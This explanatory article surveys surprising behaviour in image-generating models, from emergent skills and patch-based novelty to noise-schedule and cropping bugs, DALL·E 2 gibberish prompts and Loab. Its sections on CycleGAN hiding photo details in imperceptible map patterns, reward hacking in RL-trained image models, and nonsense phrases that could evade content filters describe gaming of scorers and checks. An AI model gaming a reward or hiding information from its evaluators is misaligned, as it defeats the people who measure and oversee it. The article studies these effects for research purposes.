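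The scoring objection is weaker here than for exact spelling, because OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each reasoning edit from 0 to 2 and could give partial credit. The order of the skills also makes sense, since editing depends on both understanding and generation. When the researchers removed the part of the input that carries a picture's meaning, the score for ordinary editing hardly changed, but the score for reasoning edits fell by 16%.

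The cause is harder to establish because Deng and colleagues changed several things partway through training. They raised the resolution of the generated pictures, lengthened the context the model could use, and changed the mixture of data. The share of web examples that interleave text with pictures, which they expected to teach complex editing, rose from 5% to 15%. They report that the higher resolution left ordinary editing largely unaffected, but that doesn't separate the effect of more training from the effect of different training. BAGEL shows that abilities arrive in an order, but not that more of the same training would have produced all of them.

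### Visual tasks without special training

A stronger claim is that models acquire skills their makers never set as a goal. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested this on Veo 3, Google's video-generating model. They gave it a starting picture and a written instruction, with no extra training. They tried 62 tasks 12 times each and judged the results themselves, then measured seven tasks more systematically, generating 18,384 videos in all.

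Results on the 62 tasks varied widely. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photo in all 12 attempts and traced the edges of objects in 11. It guided a mouse through a maze to cheese in two attempts, and succeeded only once each at colouring a black-and-white picture and popping numbered bubbles in the right order. Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success as a sign that the ability exists and a high success rate as a sign that it is reliable. One success in 12 is weak evidence of an ability when a lucky guess could solve the task.

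The larger tests compared Veo 3 with Veo 2, released a few months earlier. On five-by-five mazes, Veo 3 found a valid path at least once in ten attempts for 78% of mazes, against 14% for Veo 2. Its best edge-tracing score in ten attempts was 0.77, while a specialist program scores 0.90. In another test, Veo 3 had to line up all the animals in a picture, which contained between one and nine, and the researchers checked only their number. It got the number right within ten attempts up to 93% of the time, but random guessing would succeed about 69% of the time with ten tries.

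Some failures were systematic. In visual analogies, where the model has to apply to one object a change shown in another, Veo 3 handled changes of colour and size but did worse than chance on reflections and rotations. Other failures depended on how the prompt was worded. In a task about completing symmetrical patterns, the best and worst prompts differed by 64 percentage points on random patterns, so a single failed prompt is weak evidence of what the model can do.

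Google's service uses a language model to rewrite prompts before they reach Veo, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the simple sudoku puzzles. They therefore gave the pictures for three other tasks, including the mazes, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that can read images. It could not reliably solve them, which makes it more likely that the video model solved them itself. The comparison with Veo 2 has a different weakness, because the two versions may differ in more than scale.

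Nobody outside Google can check what Veo 3's training data contained, and videos that demonstrate edge detection or maze solving exist online. "Not trained for the task" therefore means that Google didn't set the task as a training goal, though the training data may have included examples of it.

A follow-up from Google DeepMind deals with this problem directly. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, invented a colour change that no training set was likely to contain. If r, g and b are a pixel's red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, the new values are

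r_new = 255 − b, g_new = g, b_new = (r + 128) mod 256

They described this rule in words to Gemini Omni 1.1, a newer Google model. With the description alone, the result was typically no closer to the right answer than the untouched picture. Adding one worked example to the prompt, with the model's weights unchanged, reduced the error in 31 of the 32 prompt layouts they tried for still pictures, and four examples reduced it further in 28.

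Familiarity with the task can't explain this improvement, but the model may not have inferred the rule from the examples either. A single finished picture, without its original, helped almost as much as a complete before-and-after pair, so the example may mainly have shown the model what the result should look like. On several other tasks, such as mazes and simulated grids, Gemini Omni improved more gradually with more examples, which is more like learning a rule. But too many examples sometimes made results worse, because the models mixed elements from different examples.

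Still-image models also have skills they were not trained for. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (Di, Wang and Xie, 2026) compared 20 models on 11 public benchmarks without adapting the generators to the tasks. In one task, the model had to find the object that fit an indirect description, then paint it white and everything else black. Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 70.3 out of 100 for overlap with the correct area, and the best specialist system scored 62.5. On Japanese comics, which specialist systems rarely train on, Nano Banana 2 scored 55.4 and the best specialist scored 18.0. Specialists still led on standard photographs.

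An image model can make attractive pictures without having this skill. On the indirect descriptions, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored 41.6 and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 scored 21.3, while Seedream 4.5 failed to produce usable masks. A common error was to redraw the scene instead of marking it. Di and colleagues can't rule out related examples in a company's training data, though they think detailed masks for comics are probably rare.

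A little training can make such skills much more useful. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026) describes Vision Banana, a version of Google's Nano Banana Pro tuned on its original training data plus a small amount of data from vision tasks. It matched or beat specialist systems at several tasks, including marking objects and estimating distances, and still generated pictures as well as before. The small amount of new data suggests that Nano Banana Pro already had much of the ability. However, a skill that developers have trained a model to perform is no longer unprogrammed in the same sense.

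### New pictures from old patches

These studies all show that unprogrammed abilities exist, but they only partly explain how a network produces something new. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) gives a mathematical explanation for one basic ability of diffusion models, making pictures that differ from all their training pictures.

A diffusion model that met its training goal perfectly would never make a new picture. To remove noise as well as possible, it has to estimate which training picture the noisy one came from. As the noisy picture gets closer to one training picture, that picture becomes a more probable origin, so the next step pulls the noisy picture closer still. This continues until the model has reproduced the training picture exactly. So a model that makes an original picture has fallen short of its goal, and the question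 is why it does so in such a sensible way.

Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of a picture. This design limits the networks in two ways. They are local, meaning that they compute the change to each pixel only from the patch around it. They are also shift-equivariant, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so they treat a patch the same way wherever it lies.

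They then worked out the best possible way to remove noise under both limits. In simplified notation, the direction in which pixel i should change is

d_i = Σ_p W_i(p) · (√a_t · c_p − v_i) / (1 − a_t)

The sum runs over every patch p from every position in every training picture. v_i is the pixel's current value, c_p is the value at the centre of patch p, and a_t is a number that falls from 1 for a clean picture to 0 for pure noise. W_i(p) is the probability that the noisy patch around pixel i began as patch p. So each pixel's value moves towards the centre values of the training patches that its surroundings most resemble.

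Either limit alone would produce less variety. Equivariance alone would let the model make only shifted copies of whole training pictures. If the model had locality but not equivariance, it could combine patches from different pictures, but would have to keep each patch in its original position. With both, it can place any patch wherever it fits its neighbours, creating a patchwork of training patches. The number of possible patchworks grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

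The smallest example has a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect learner could make only those two. A model that works from three-by-three patches can make any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Stripes two or more pixels wide meet this condition, so the model can draw stripes although neither training picture contains any.

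The theory also predicts the particular pictures a network will produce. Kamb and Ganguli gave trained networks and their formula the same starting noise and compared the results pixel by pixel. The formula needs no training of its own, but it uses the training pictures and one measurement from the networks, which is how the patch size shrinks as the picture becomes clearer. They measured agreement with r², which equals 1 for a perfect match. Its median was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-predicted network on each of four datasets: handwritten digits, clothing, small photographs of objects, and faces.

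The networks trained on clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formula produced the same faulty garments from the same noise. By the late steps, each patch is less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere. New designs and extra trouser legs both come from the same two limits, though a viewer might call the first creative and the second a bug. Nobody programmed either result, and neither requires a hidden intention or a sudden leap in the network's ability.

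This kind of novelty also doesn't fit the term "emergent capability" well, if that means an ability that appears unpredictably with scale. It comes from a restriction on the network, and a network with fewer restrictions could come closer to the perfect learner that only copies.

The formula becomes less accurate for networks with attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. When Kamb and Ganguli tested one such network on the small photographs, the median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 they got by assuming that the network only memorised its training pictures. Often the network seemed to start from a similar patchwork and turn it into a more coherent object, for example by separating an animal from its background. The theory doesn't yet explain how attention, which many larger image models depend on, does this.

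Later work has extended the idea without removing this limit. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) applies locality and equivariance to diffusion models that use a fixed vocabulary of tokens instead of continuous values. It finds that the explanation weakens when the patches are large or the dataset is small for the size of the vocabulary. If a patch covers the whole picture, the best predictor again matches entire training examples. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) accepts Kamb and Ganguli's account for convolutional networks and looks for a simpler description that replaces the full set of training pictures with a few parameters.

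## Surprises produced by training goals and technical settings

The three-legged trousers in Kamb and Ganguli's experiment came from limits built into the network. Other surprises come from the score the network is trained to improve, or from a mistake in how engineers prepared the data, added the noise or ran the sampler. Outsiders easily confuse these two causes, because a trick the network learned to raise its score can look like a display fault, and a wrong number in a training script can look like a learned style.

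### The map that contained a photograph

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) studied CycleGAN, a method for converting pictures from one style to another. CycleGAN trains two networks together. In this study, network F turned aerial photographs into street maps, and network G turned maps back into photographs. The method doesn't require matching pairs, so the researchers gave it about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps.

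Training pursued two goals. The generated pictures had to look real to two further networks, which learned to tell real maps and photographs from generated ones. A picture also had to survive a round trip. If F turned a photograph x into a map, G had to recover x from that map, and the same applied to a map y in the other direction. The round-trip loss measures how badly this fails:

L = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

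The double bars stand for the difference between two pictures. The hope was that G could rebuild the photograph only if F recorded the roads and buildings correctly.

These goals conflict because many different photographs share the same map. A street map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of each tree, so G can't recover them from an ordinary map. But if F drew every tree, the result would no longer look like a real map. During training, F learned to satisfy both goals by hiding the missing details in the map as variations too faint for people to see.

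Chu and colleagues noticed that the rebuilt photographs contained details the maps did not appear to show. One photograph perfectly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof looked plain grey in the map. When they increased the map's local contrast, a fine pattern appeared in areas that had looked blank.

They then damaged the maps slightly and measured how much the rebuilt photographs changed. Random noise of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 did nearly as much harm as far stronger noise. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, in which neighbouring pixels change together, had little effect. G was therefore getting most of its information from the faint, fine pattern, not the visible map.

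In another test, they pasted a tree onto a grass field in two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G rebuilt a photograph with both trees. They could also make G produce a photograph of their choice from almost any map by adding the right faint pattern. The pattern needed became weaker as training went on, so G was becoming more sensitive to such signals while F was learning to write them. Neither network had to plan this, because any trace in the map that helped G lowered the loss, and training strengthened it.

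The newsletter Import AI (2017) reported the finding soberly that December, describing extra information that helps the network reconstruct its source images. A year later, TechCrunch brought the story to a wider public with *This clever AI hid data from its creators to cheat* (Coldewey, 2018). The article was more careful than its headline. Coldewey wrote that computers "do exactly what you tell them to do" and called the episode "almost the opposite" of machines getting smarter, since the network had failed to learn the harder task. Hackaday's *Cheating AI Caught Hiding Data Using Steganography* (2019) also put cheating in its title, while UnHerd (2019) compared the trick to smuggling a textbook into an exam and asked whether it was evidence of creativity or cunning. Chu and colleagues had already used this language, writing in quotation marks that the model learns to "cheat", and Chu and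 Zhmoginov presented the work at a workshop called "Machine Deception".

"Cheating" is a fair description of the result, because the networks scored well without learning what the test was meant to teach. But the word also suggests that they knowingly broke a rule, and the loss contained no rule against hidden signals. Although nobody programmed the encoding, nothing in the experiment suggests that it appeared at some threshold of scale. The code correctly minimised the loss that people had written, so any fault lay in the choice of that loss.

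### Writing the number instead of drawing it

Reinforcement learning gives a training goal even more influence over what an image model draws. The model generates pictures, a separate program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring pictures more likely. Black, Janner and colleagues applied this method to an early version of Stable Diffusion in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

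One reward measured how well a picture matched its prompt. To avoid paying people to judge the pictures, the researchers had the captioning model LLaVA write a short description of each one. Another program then compared the description with the prompt, and the reward was higher the closer their meanings were.

This worked badly when the prompt specified a number of animals. The image model learned to write something like the number in the picture, which led LLaVA to rate the count as correct. When asked for six turtles, it produced a picture of eight under the words "sixx ttutttas". Rough lettering was an easier way to earn the reward than drawing exactly six turtles, but someone who saw only this picture might think that the model was trying to label its work or had begun to develop lettering as a new skill.

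Other rewards had equally literal results. When the researchers rewarded pictures that were hard to compress into a small file, the model eventually produced only static, which is very hard to compress. When they rewarded high scores from a program trained on people's ratings of pictures, the model switched from natural-looking images to artistic drawings.

The same method also taught the model real skills. Before training, it never managed to draw a dolphin riding a bike. Training on many animals and three activities improved results even on such difficult prompts, and also on activities outside the training set, such as taking an exam. Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, although nobody had rewarded that directly. Black and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Pictures of animals doing human activities may mostly be cartoons in the original training data, in which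 case the model already had this tendency. Or LLaVA may recognise cartoons more easily, which would make the change a side effect of the reward. We can't tell which is right from the pictures alone.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give a formula that helps explain why a small error in the scorer can have such a large effect. Engineers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a strength β. If training reached the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the relative probability of two pictures A and B would be

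p(A) / p(B) = [p₀(A) / p₀(B)] · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Here p₀ is a picture's probability under the original model and r is its reward. Suppose the original model was equally likely to make pictures A and B, but the scorer wrongly gives A 0.1 more than B. With β = 0.04, the trained model would make A about 12 times as often as B. With β = 0.01, it would make A about 22,000 times as often. Real training doesn't fully reach this ideal, but a weaker penalty (smaller β) still lets the scorer's mistakes affect the results more.

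### Reward hacking in newer models

Reward hacking like that of the turtle picture has persisted in newer image models. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward for legible text. The text became much more legible, but the pictures became noisy and less varied, and followed complex prompts less well. They then trained the model with GARDO, their modified training goal, which compares the main reward with scores from two other models and penalises only the roughly 10% of pictures whose reward looks suspiciously high by comparison. GARDO also gives more credit to good pictures that differ from others made from the same prompt.

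| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Legible text | Following complex prompts | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.58 | 0.63 | 21.84 |
| Text reward, no penalty | 0.93 | 0.52 | 18.15 |
| Text reward with GARDO | 0.92 | 0.65 | 21.60 |

The two trained versions had the same number of training steps and nearly the same text score, so the damage was not necessary for better lettering.

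Reinforcement learning also improved counting. He and colleagues trained the model on prompts for one to nine objects and tested it on prompts for ten, where the original model succeeded only 1% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 28%, and GARDO to 38%. Training on a count can improve counting or produce a picture with "sixx" written on it, depending on what the scorer accepts. A program that finds and counts objects gives no credit for a written number.

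The most systematic study of these failures is by Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the image model Janus-Pro with several rewards. A reward based on human preferences led to vivid, over-saturated colours. Rewards for matching the prompt led to simple scenes with the requested objects in the middle. Every reward they tested also led to malformed pictures, with bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining two rewards helped only partly.

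To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. The two pictures in each pair had the same prompt, but only one had a visible defect. They checked whether eight existing reward models gave the clean picture a higher score, counting a tie as half a success. The success rates ranged from 39% to 68%, compared with 50% for random guessing. An object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the pairs, presumably because a chair with a deformed leg still counts as a chair. Training on such scores gives a model little or no extra reward for drawing the leg properly.

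The researchers then built a scorer for defects, called ArtifactReward, which got 80% on the same pairs. They tested its effect on training with WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates pictures. For the larger version of Janus-Pro, training on human preferences alone lowered the realism score from 0.55 to 0.47. Adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.66, although the beauty score fell from 0.65 to 0.58. The smaller version's realism score started at only 0.36, and every reward raised it, even without ArtifactReward. A reward can therefore improve a weak model overall while still introducing particular faults.

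Much stronger models have the same problem. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million human votes between pairs of pictures. They combined it with checks on whether a picture followed the prompt to train FLUX.2-dev, a model with 32 billion parameters. People preferred the trained model to the original in blind tests. But when the researchers examined 205 of its failures, they found two recurring exploits. The model added unrequested garbled text, for example on a napkin, and it drifted towards photographic realism even when the prompt asked for a storybook illustration.

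Garbled text on a napkin could easily be mistaken for a software fault, or even a hidden message. Ban and colleagues could trace it to the reward because they could give the original and trained models the same prompts. They then added detectors for the two exploits. If a detector found one, it cancelled any preference reward above the average, but a picture received no extra reward for avoiding the exploit. When they instead rewarded the model for satisfying the detectors, its pictures beat the original's only 53% of the time, compared with 63% when the detectors could only cancel reward.

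Reward hacking doesn't always appear. Ban and colleagues put Ideogram 4, another current model, through the first stage of the same training and saw no clear exploits. But they found that such training could badly damage its lettering, so they added a reward for legible text.

### Why Stable Diffusion struggled with black and white

Some unexpected behaviour is unrelated to rewards. Several versions of Stable Diffusion produced images of medium brightness whatever the prompt, with an average always around 0 on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white). Even the prompt "Solid black color" didn't produce a black image. A user might have concluded that the model was biased towards soft light or couldn't interpret the word "black".

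Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, traced the problem to the noise schedule, the list of values that sets how much noise training adds at each step. If ᾱ_t is the product of all the values (1 − β) up to step t, the noisy picture at that step is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x_0 is the original picture and ε is random noise. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the strength of what remains of the picture with the strength of the noise:

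SNR(t) = ᾱ_t / (1 − ᾱ_t)

At the last step this ratio should be zero, because the sampler starts from pure noise when it makes a new picture. In Stable Diffusion's schedule, which has 1,000 steps, the final value was 0.004682. Putting this into the first formula gives

x_1000 = 0.068265 · x_0 + 0.997667 · ε

So the network never saw pure noise during training. Nearly 7% of the original picture's amplitude was still there, even at the last step.

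Such a picture looks like static to a person, but its average brightness can still be measured. In a grid of 64 by 64 values, for example, the noise in the 4,096 values largely cancels out, so the average of the noise is typically within about 0.016 of zero. A completely white picture shifts the average by 0.068, more than four times as much. The network could therefore learn to infer the brightness of the finished picture from the average of the static.

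This worked in training, but not when someone used the model. The sampler then supplied pure noise, whose average is close to zero, and the network processed it as if it came from a picture of medium brightness. This weakened the effect of the word "black" in the prompt.

A second mistake made this worse. To save time, a sampler usually runs only some of the 1,000 steps, and several popular implementations left out step 1,000. With ten steps, for example, they ran steps 901, 801, 701 and so on down to 1. The network therefore received pure noise labelled as step 901, but for that step it had been trained on images that retained even more of the picture than at step 1,000.

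Lin and colleagues made four changes:

- They rescaled the schedule so that the final signal-to-noise ratio was exactly zero.
- They changed what the network predicts. With pure noise as its input, predicting the noise only means copying the input, which teaches it nothing about pictures. The new target combines the noise and the picture, and at the last step it depends only on the picture.
- They made the sampler start at the last step.
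- They limited the side effects of guidance, a standard technique that exaggerates the prompt's influence on the picture, because it now tended to overexpose the results.

The researchers then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the changes for another 50,000 steps. For a fair comparison, they gave a second copy the same extra training without the changes. They compared image quality using two common measures, FID and the Inception Score. FID measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, and the Inception Score is higher when pictures are varied and easy to recognise.

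| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Official version | 23.76 | 32.84 |
| Extra training, no changes | 22.96 | 34.11 |
| Extra training with the four changes | 21.66 | 36.16 |

The extra training accounts for a little over a third of the improvement on each measure, and the four changes account for the rest. Neither score measures brightness directly, so the sample pictures are clearer evidence about it. They show that the corrected model could produce a solid black background and a white studio when prompted.

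Only part of this was a configuration bug. An engineer can correct the sampler's starting step without changing the weights. But the wrong schedule had already affected the weights, so correcting it also required more training. A technical mistake can thus become a real trait of a model, even though nobody chose it and no reward encouraged it.

One early workaround for the flaw, offset noise, shifts all the noise in a colour channel by the same random amount during training, so that the network learns not to rely on that channel's average. SDXL, the 2023 successor to these models, used a small amount of offset noise. Lin and colleagues object that the technique hides the mismatch without removing it and can make pictures too bright or too dark.

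*Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) describes a more direct repair, which raises the ratio of noise to picture at the starting point to 20,000, compared with about 14.6 in Stable Diffusion's original schedule. In practice, a ratio between 136 and 317 was enough to stop the model from treating the starting noise as if it contained a trace of the picture.

Many newer models avoid the problem by design. FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4 both use flow matching, a relative of diffusion that trains on mixtures of noise and picture. *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) uses a common version, in which the noise has a weight of 1 − t and the picture a weight of t. At the starting point, t = 0, the picture's weight is zero, so the mixture is pure noise.

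### Cats without heads

Early versions of Stable Diffusion also tended to cut off the tops of their subjects. Given a prompt for a poster of a cat dressed as Napoleon, they might draw the uniform and leave out the head. This could look like a failure to learn composition or anatomy.

Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, attribute it to how engineers had prepared the training pictures. Training software handles pictures in batches, and those in each batch must be the same size. The usual solution was to resize each picture until its shorter side fitted, then cut a square from a random position along the longer side.

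Suppose a portrait is 512 pixels wide and 768 high, and the head begins 50 pixels from the top. A 512-pixel square crop can start anywhere from 0 to 256 pixels from the top, so about 80% of crops cut off part or all of the head. The caption still describes the whole subject. The network therefore correctly learns that many pictures with such captions don't show a complete head.

The researchers kept the random cropping, but during training they gave the network two extra numbers with each picture, showing how many pixels had been cropped from the top and from the left. When someone uses the model, the system sets both numbers to zero, the values for a picture with nothing cropped from those sides. Since most training pictures have their subject near the centre, the results usually do too. Setting the numbers higher makes the results look cropped again, which is good evidence that the random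 cropping caused the problem.

Podell and colleagues used a similar trick to deal with blur, telling the network each picture's original size. Small training pictures become blurry when software enlarges them, but discarding them would have removed 39% of SDXL's data. In a separate test on a standard set of photographs, telling the network the sizes improved FID from 39.76 to 36.53, while discarding the small pictures worsened it to 43.84. They gave no such measurement for cropping, only sample pictures.

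Another solution to the cropping problem is to group training pictures of similar shape, so that each batch needs little cropping. The final stage of SDXL's training also used this method. In SDXL, the cropping effect remains only as a setting that users can adjust.

### The shoe that appeared twice

Explaining the dark pictures and the missing heads required access to the training process, which users of a commercial product usually don't have. In July 2026, for example, a user of Google's developer forum posted *Image generation duplicates part of the subject without instruction*, a complaint about Gemini 3 Pro Image and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. The user had supplied a photograph of a shoe and asked for "a new design of this shoe, plain white background". In some results, the upper part of the shoe appeared a second time, higher up in the picture.

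The fault appeared both through Replicate, a company that gives developers access to other companies' models, and through Google's own Vertex AI service, so a mistake by Replicate is unlikely. The user saw it at 2K resolution, in two file formats, and only after Google replaced the preview versions of the models with the final ones. But the report leaves out how often it happened, and the change of version may have altered the weights, the settings or both.

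In *4K image generation produces repeating tiled background artifacts*, the same user reported a different fault, in which plain white backgrounds filled with repeating square patches at 4K resolution. Other customers described similar problems, and someone who had offered to investigate said they had reproduced the issue and informed "the team internally". One user suspected the step that enlarges pictures. Earlier, in *Nano Banana Pro & 3.1 Flash (preview) returning blurry/low-res output* (2026), a customer complained that the preview versions had been ignoring the requested picture size since about 18 June.

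All this makes a fault in the high-resolution part of the system plausible, for example if it processes a picture in sections and draws the shoe again in each one. But Hong and colleagues found duplicated objects in models trained with ordinary rewards, so the new versions might have learned the fault in training. The wording of the request may also contribute, since "a new design of this shoe" could lead a model to include part of the original. Nobody has published a cause for the duplicated shoes, and the confirmed fault with the backgrounds doesn't show what caused them.

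A customer could narrow down the cause by sending the same photographs and prompt at 1K, 2K and 4K and counting the duplicates. If 5% of the pictures at 2K had one, finding none in 60 pictures at 1K would make an equal rate there unlikely. A difference would point towards how the system handles resolution, though the model itself might also behave differently at larger sizes. To settle the matter, Google would have to run the final weights with the preview version's settings, and the preview weights with the final settings. If the duplicates depended on the settings, the cause would be a configuration bug. If they depended on the weights, Google could compare copies of the model saved before and after reinforcement learning to see whether a reward was responsible.

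### What a repair has to change

The answer would also determine which repairs could last. After Lin and colleagues corrected the schedule and retrained the model, nothing in its training made it return to medium brightness. Similarly, nothing in SDXL's training makes it cut off heads when the crop numbers are zero.

A learned exploit is harder to get rid of. Compressing CycleGAN's maps would destroy the hidden signal, but further training with the same loss would still favour any encoding that survived the compression. Chu and colleagues therefore proposed changing the task. One idea was to add a fourth channel to each map's three colour channels, where F could store the missing details instead of hiding them in the picture.

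Black and colleagues knew of no general way to prevent reward hacking. They checked the saved copies of each model and used the last one made before the pictures began to deteriorate. This avoids the worst results, but the reward would still favour the same exploits if training resumed. Ban and colleagues added detectors that change the goal, but only for the two exploits they had already found. *PAST* (August 2026) still described reward hacking in image models as "unresolved".

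## What image models draw when the input means little

The duplicated shoe appeared even though the customer had supplied a photograph and named the subject. Other surprising pictures come from requests that give the image model almost nothing to work with, such as a string of nonsense words or a request to repair a photo that the user didn't attach.

When a prompt means little, a chat model can ask what the user wants, but an image model can only produce a picture. Given an empty prompt, Stable Diffusion still produces portraits, living rooms and landscapes. The random seed determines which of these defaults appears, and the training data largely determine how often each kind does.

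Photo restoration shows this most clearly. If y is a damaged photo and x is a possible original, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each original:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

Here p(x) is how common pictures like x are, and p(y | x) is how likely the damage was to turn x into y. A scratch across a cheek leaves most of the face visible, so p(y | x) is close to zero for nearly every other face. But if the damage has wiped out the whole picture, every original would have left the same blank sheet, so p(y | x) is the same for all of them and the formula reduces to p(x). A model that has learned restoration perfectly would therefore "restore" a blank sheet by drawing some picture from its defaults, whereas a person would decline to restore it.

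An image model can also fall back on defaults when a prompt contradicts itself. It can't draw an empty room full of people, for example, so it may follow whichever half of the prompt has the stronger associations from training.

### How guidance magnifies a hint

Most diffusion models don't follow the prompt at its natural strength. They use a technique that Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans described in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training, the software deletes the captions from some of the examples, so that one network learns to estimate the noise both with a caption and without. To make a picture, the sampler gets both estimates at each step and combines them:

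ε̂ = ε_∅ + w · (ε_c − ε_∅)

ε_∅ is the estimate without a prompt (the unconditional prediction), ε_c is the estimate with prompt c (the conditional prediction), and w is the guidance scale. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the sampler uses the conditional prediction as it stands. Stable Diffusion users often set w to about 7.5, which exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes.

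If a prompt means nothing to the network, its noise estimates with and without the prompt are the same, and the picture comes from the model's defaults at any value of w. But few prompts are completely meaningless to it. The same formula applies when the noise estimates are converted into estimates of the finished picture. If the estimated brightness is 0.50 without the prompt and 0.52 with it, the formula gives 0.65 at w = 7.5.

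Guidance has a similar effect on the subject of the picture. It roughly changes the probability of a picture x to

p_w(x) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)^w

where p(c | x) is how likely the prompt would be as a caption for x. The match is only rough because the sampler applies guidance separately at each noise level. Suppose a made-up word is just 20% more likely to go with a picture of a bird than with a picture of a fish, and that the model otherwise draws both equally often. Since 1.2^7.5 is about 3.9, the model will now draw nearly four birds for every fish. Someone who tried the word a few times could easily conclude that it meant "bird".

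### The hidden vocabulary of DALL·E 2

In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (May 2022), Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis of the University of Texas at Austin made such a claim about DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image model at the time. The model was bad at lettering. When they asked for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, it drew the farmers with lines of gibberish. They typed the gibberish back in as prompts, and "Vicootes" produced vegetables while "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. They suggested the farmers might be discussing birds that had got into their crops.

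In "Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2", Daras and Dimakis took a nonsense phrase from the text in a generated picture of two whales talking about food. When they used the phrase as a prompt, they got pictures of seafood. Two other phrases, "Apoploe vesrreaitais" and "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", seemed to mean birds and insects, and a prompt for the first eating the second produced birds eating insects. They warned that people might use such phrases to get around filters that look for forbidden terms.

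Daras and Dimakis made more cautious claims in their paper than the story of a secret language that spread online. They reported that the insect phrase produced insects only about half the time, and mostly other animals the rest of the time. Benjamin Hilton, a researcher who posted a series of tests on Twitter soon afterwards, found it even less stable. When he added "3D render" to the insect phrase, he got sea creatures. If the phrase had meant "insects", he should have got insects in the new style. The bird phrase gave more consistent results. Hilton's best guess was that this was due to chance, or that the phrase looked like the Latin name of a species.

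Hilton's second suggestion fits the way these models process text. The text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, splits unfamiliar words into fragments from its training data. It breaks "Apoploe" into "apo", "plo" and "e". One Twitter user pointed out that the names of two bird families, Apodidae (swifts) and Ploceidae (weavers), begin with "apo" and "plo". On its own this is weak evidence, since anyone who searches enough Latin names will find a match for almost any fragment.

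Raphaël Millière ran a better test in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022). He built new words out of pieces of real ones and checked whether the pictures matched the intended meaning. "Uccoisegeljaros", which joins parts of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, produced pictures of birds. "Falaiscoglieklippantilado", made the same way, produced cliffs. Because Millière chose each meaning before he saw any pictures, he could not fit the explanation to the results.

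Weak associations between word fragments and birds, magnified by guidance, can explain why a nonsense phrase usually produces birds. They don't show that the farmers' subtitles meant anything. OpenAI noted in its DALL·E 2 paper that the model generated images from a compressed summary of the picture that kept little information about spelling, so the gibberish lettering is unsurprising. Some of that gibberish contained fragments of real words, and Daras and Dimakis noticed the phrases that gave striking results.

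### Loab and the negative prompt

A negative prompt tells the sampler what to avoid. In the usual method, the estimate for the unwanted description, ε_n, takes the place of the unconditional prediction:

ε̂ = ε_n + w · (ε_c − ε_n)

Users often ask for a portrait, for example, and list "blurry" as a negative prompt. This works well because the ordinary prompt c still supplies a target. If the user enters a negative prompt and nothing else, c is empty, and the formula becomes

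ε̂ = ε_n + w · (ε_∅ − ε_n)

The sampler then starts from the unwanted description and moves away from it, past the model's defaults. Suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and is 0.5 for the defaults and 0.3 for the negative prompt "dark". At w = 7.5 the calculation gives 1.8, far beyond white. We can at least predict the direction for brightness, but a description of a person involves thousands of features, and reversing them all at once doesn't describe anything in particular. Nobody has chosen a target, so the result depends on which pictures the model associates least with the description.

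In April 2022, the artist Steph Maj Swanson, who posts as Supercomposite, was experimenting with negative prompts and asked an image model for the opposite of the actor Marlon Brando. The model produced what looked like a company logo, with a city skyline and the letters "DIGITA PNTICS". Swanson then asked for the opposite of that logo, to see whether Brando would come back. Instead the model produced several pictures of the same older woman, with a desolate expression and red patches on her cheeks. One picture included letters that looked like "Loab", which became her name.

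The second prompt described only a logo, so there was no reason for Brando to return. Several pictures showed the same woman, which is more interesting, but a strong push away from one description can also reduce variety by steering different starting noise towards the same few pictures.

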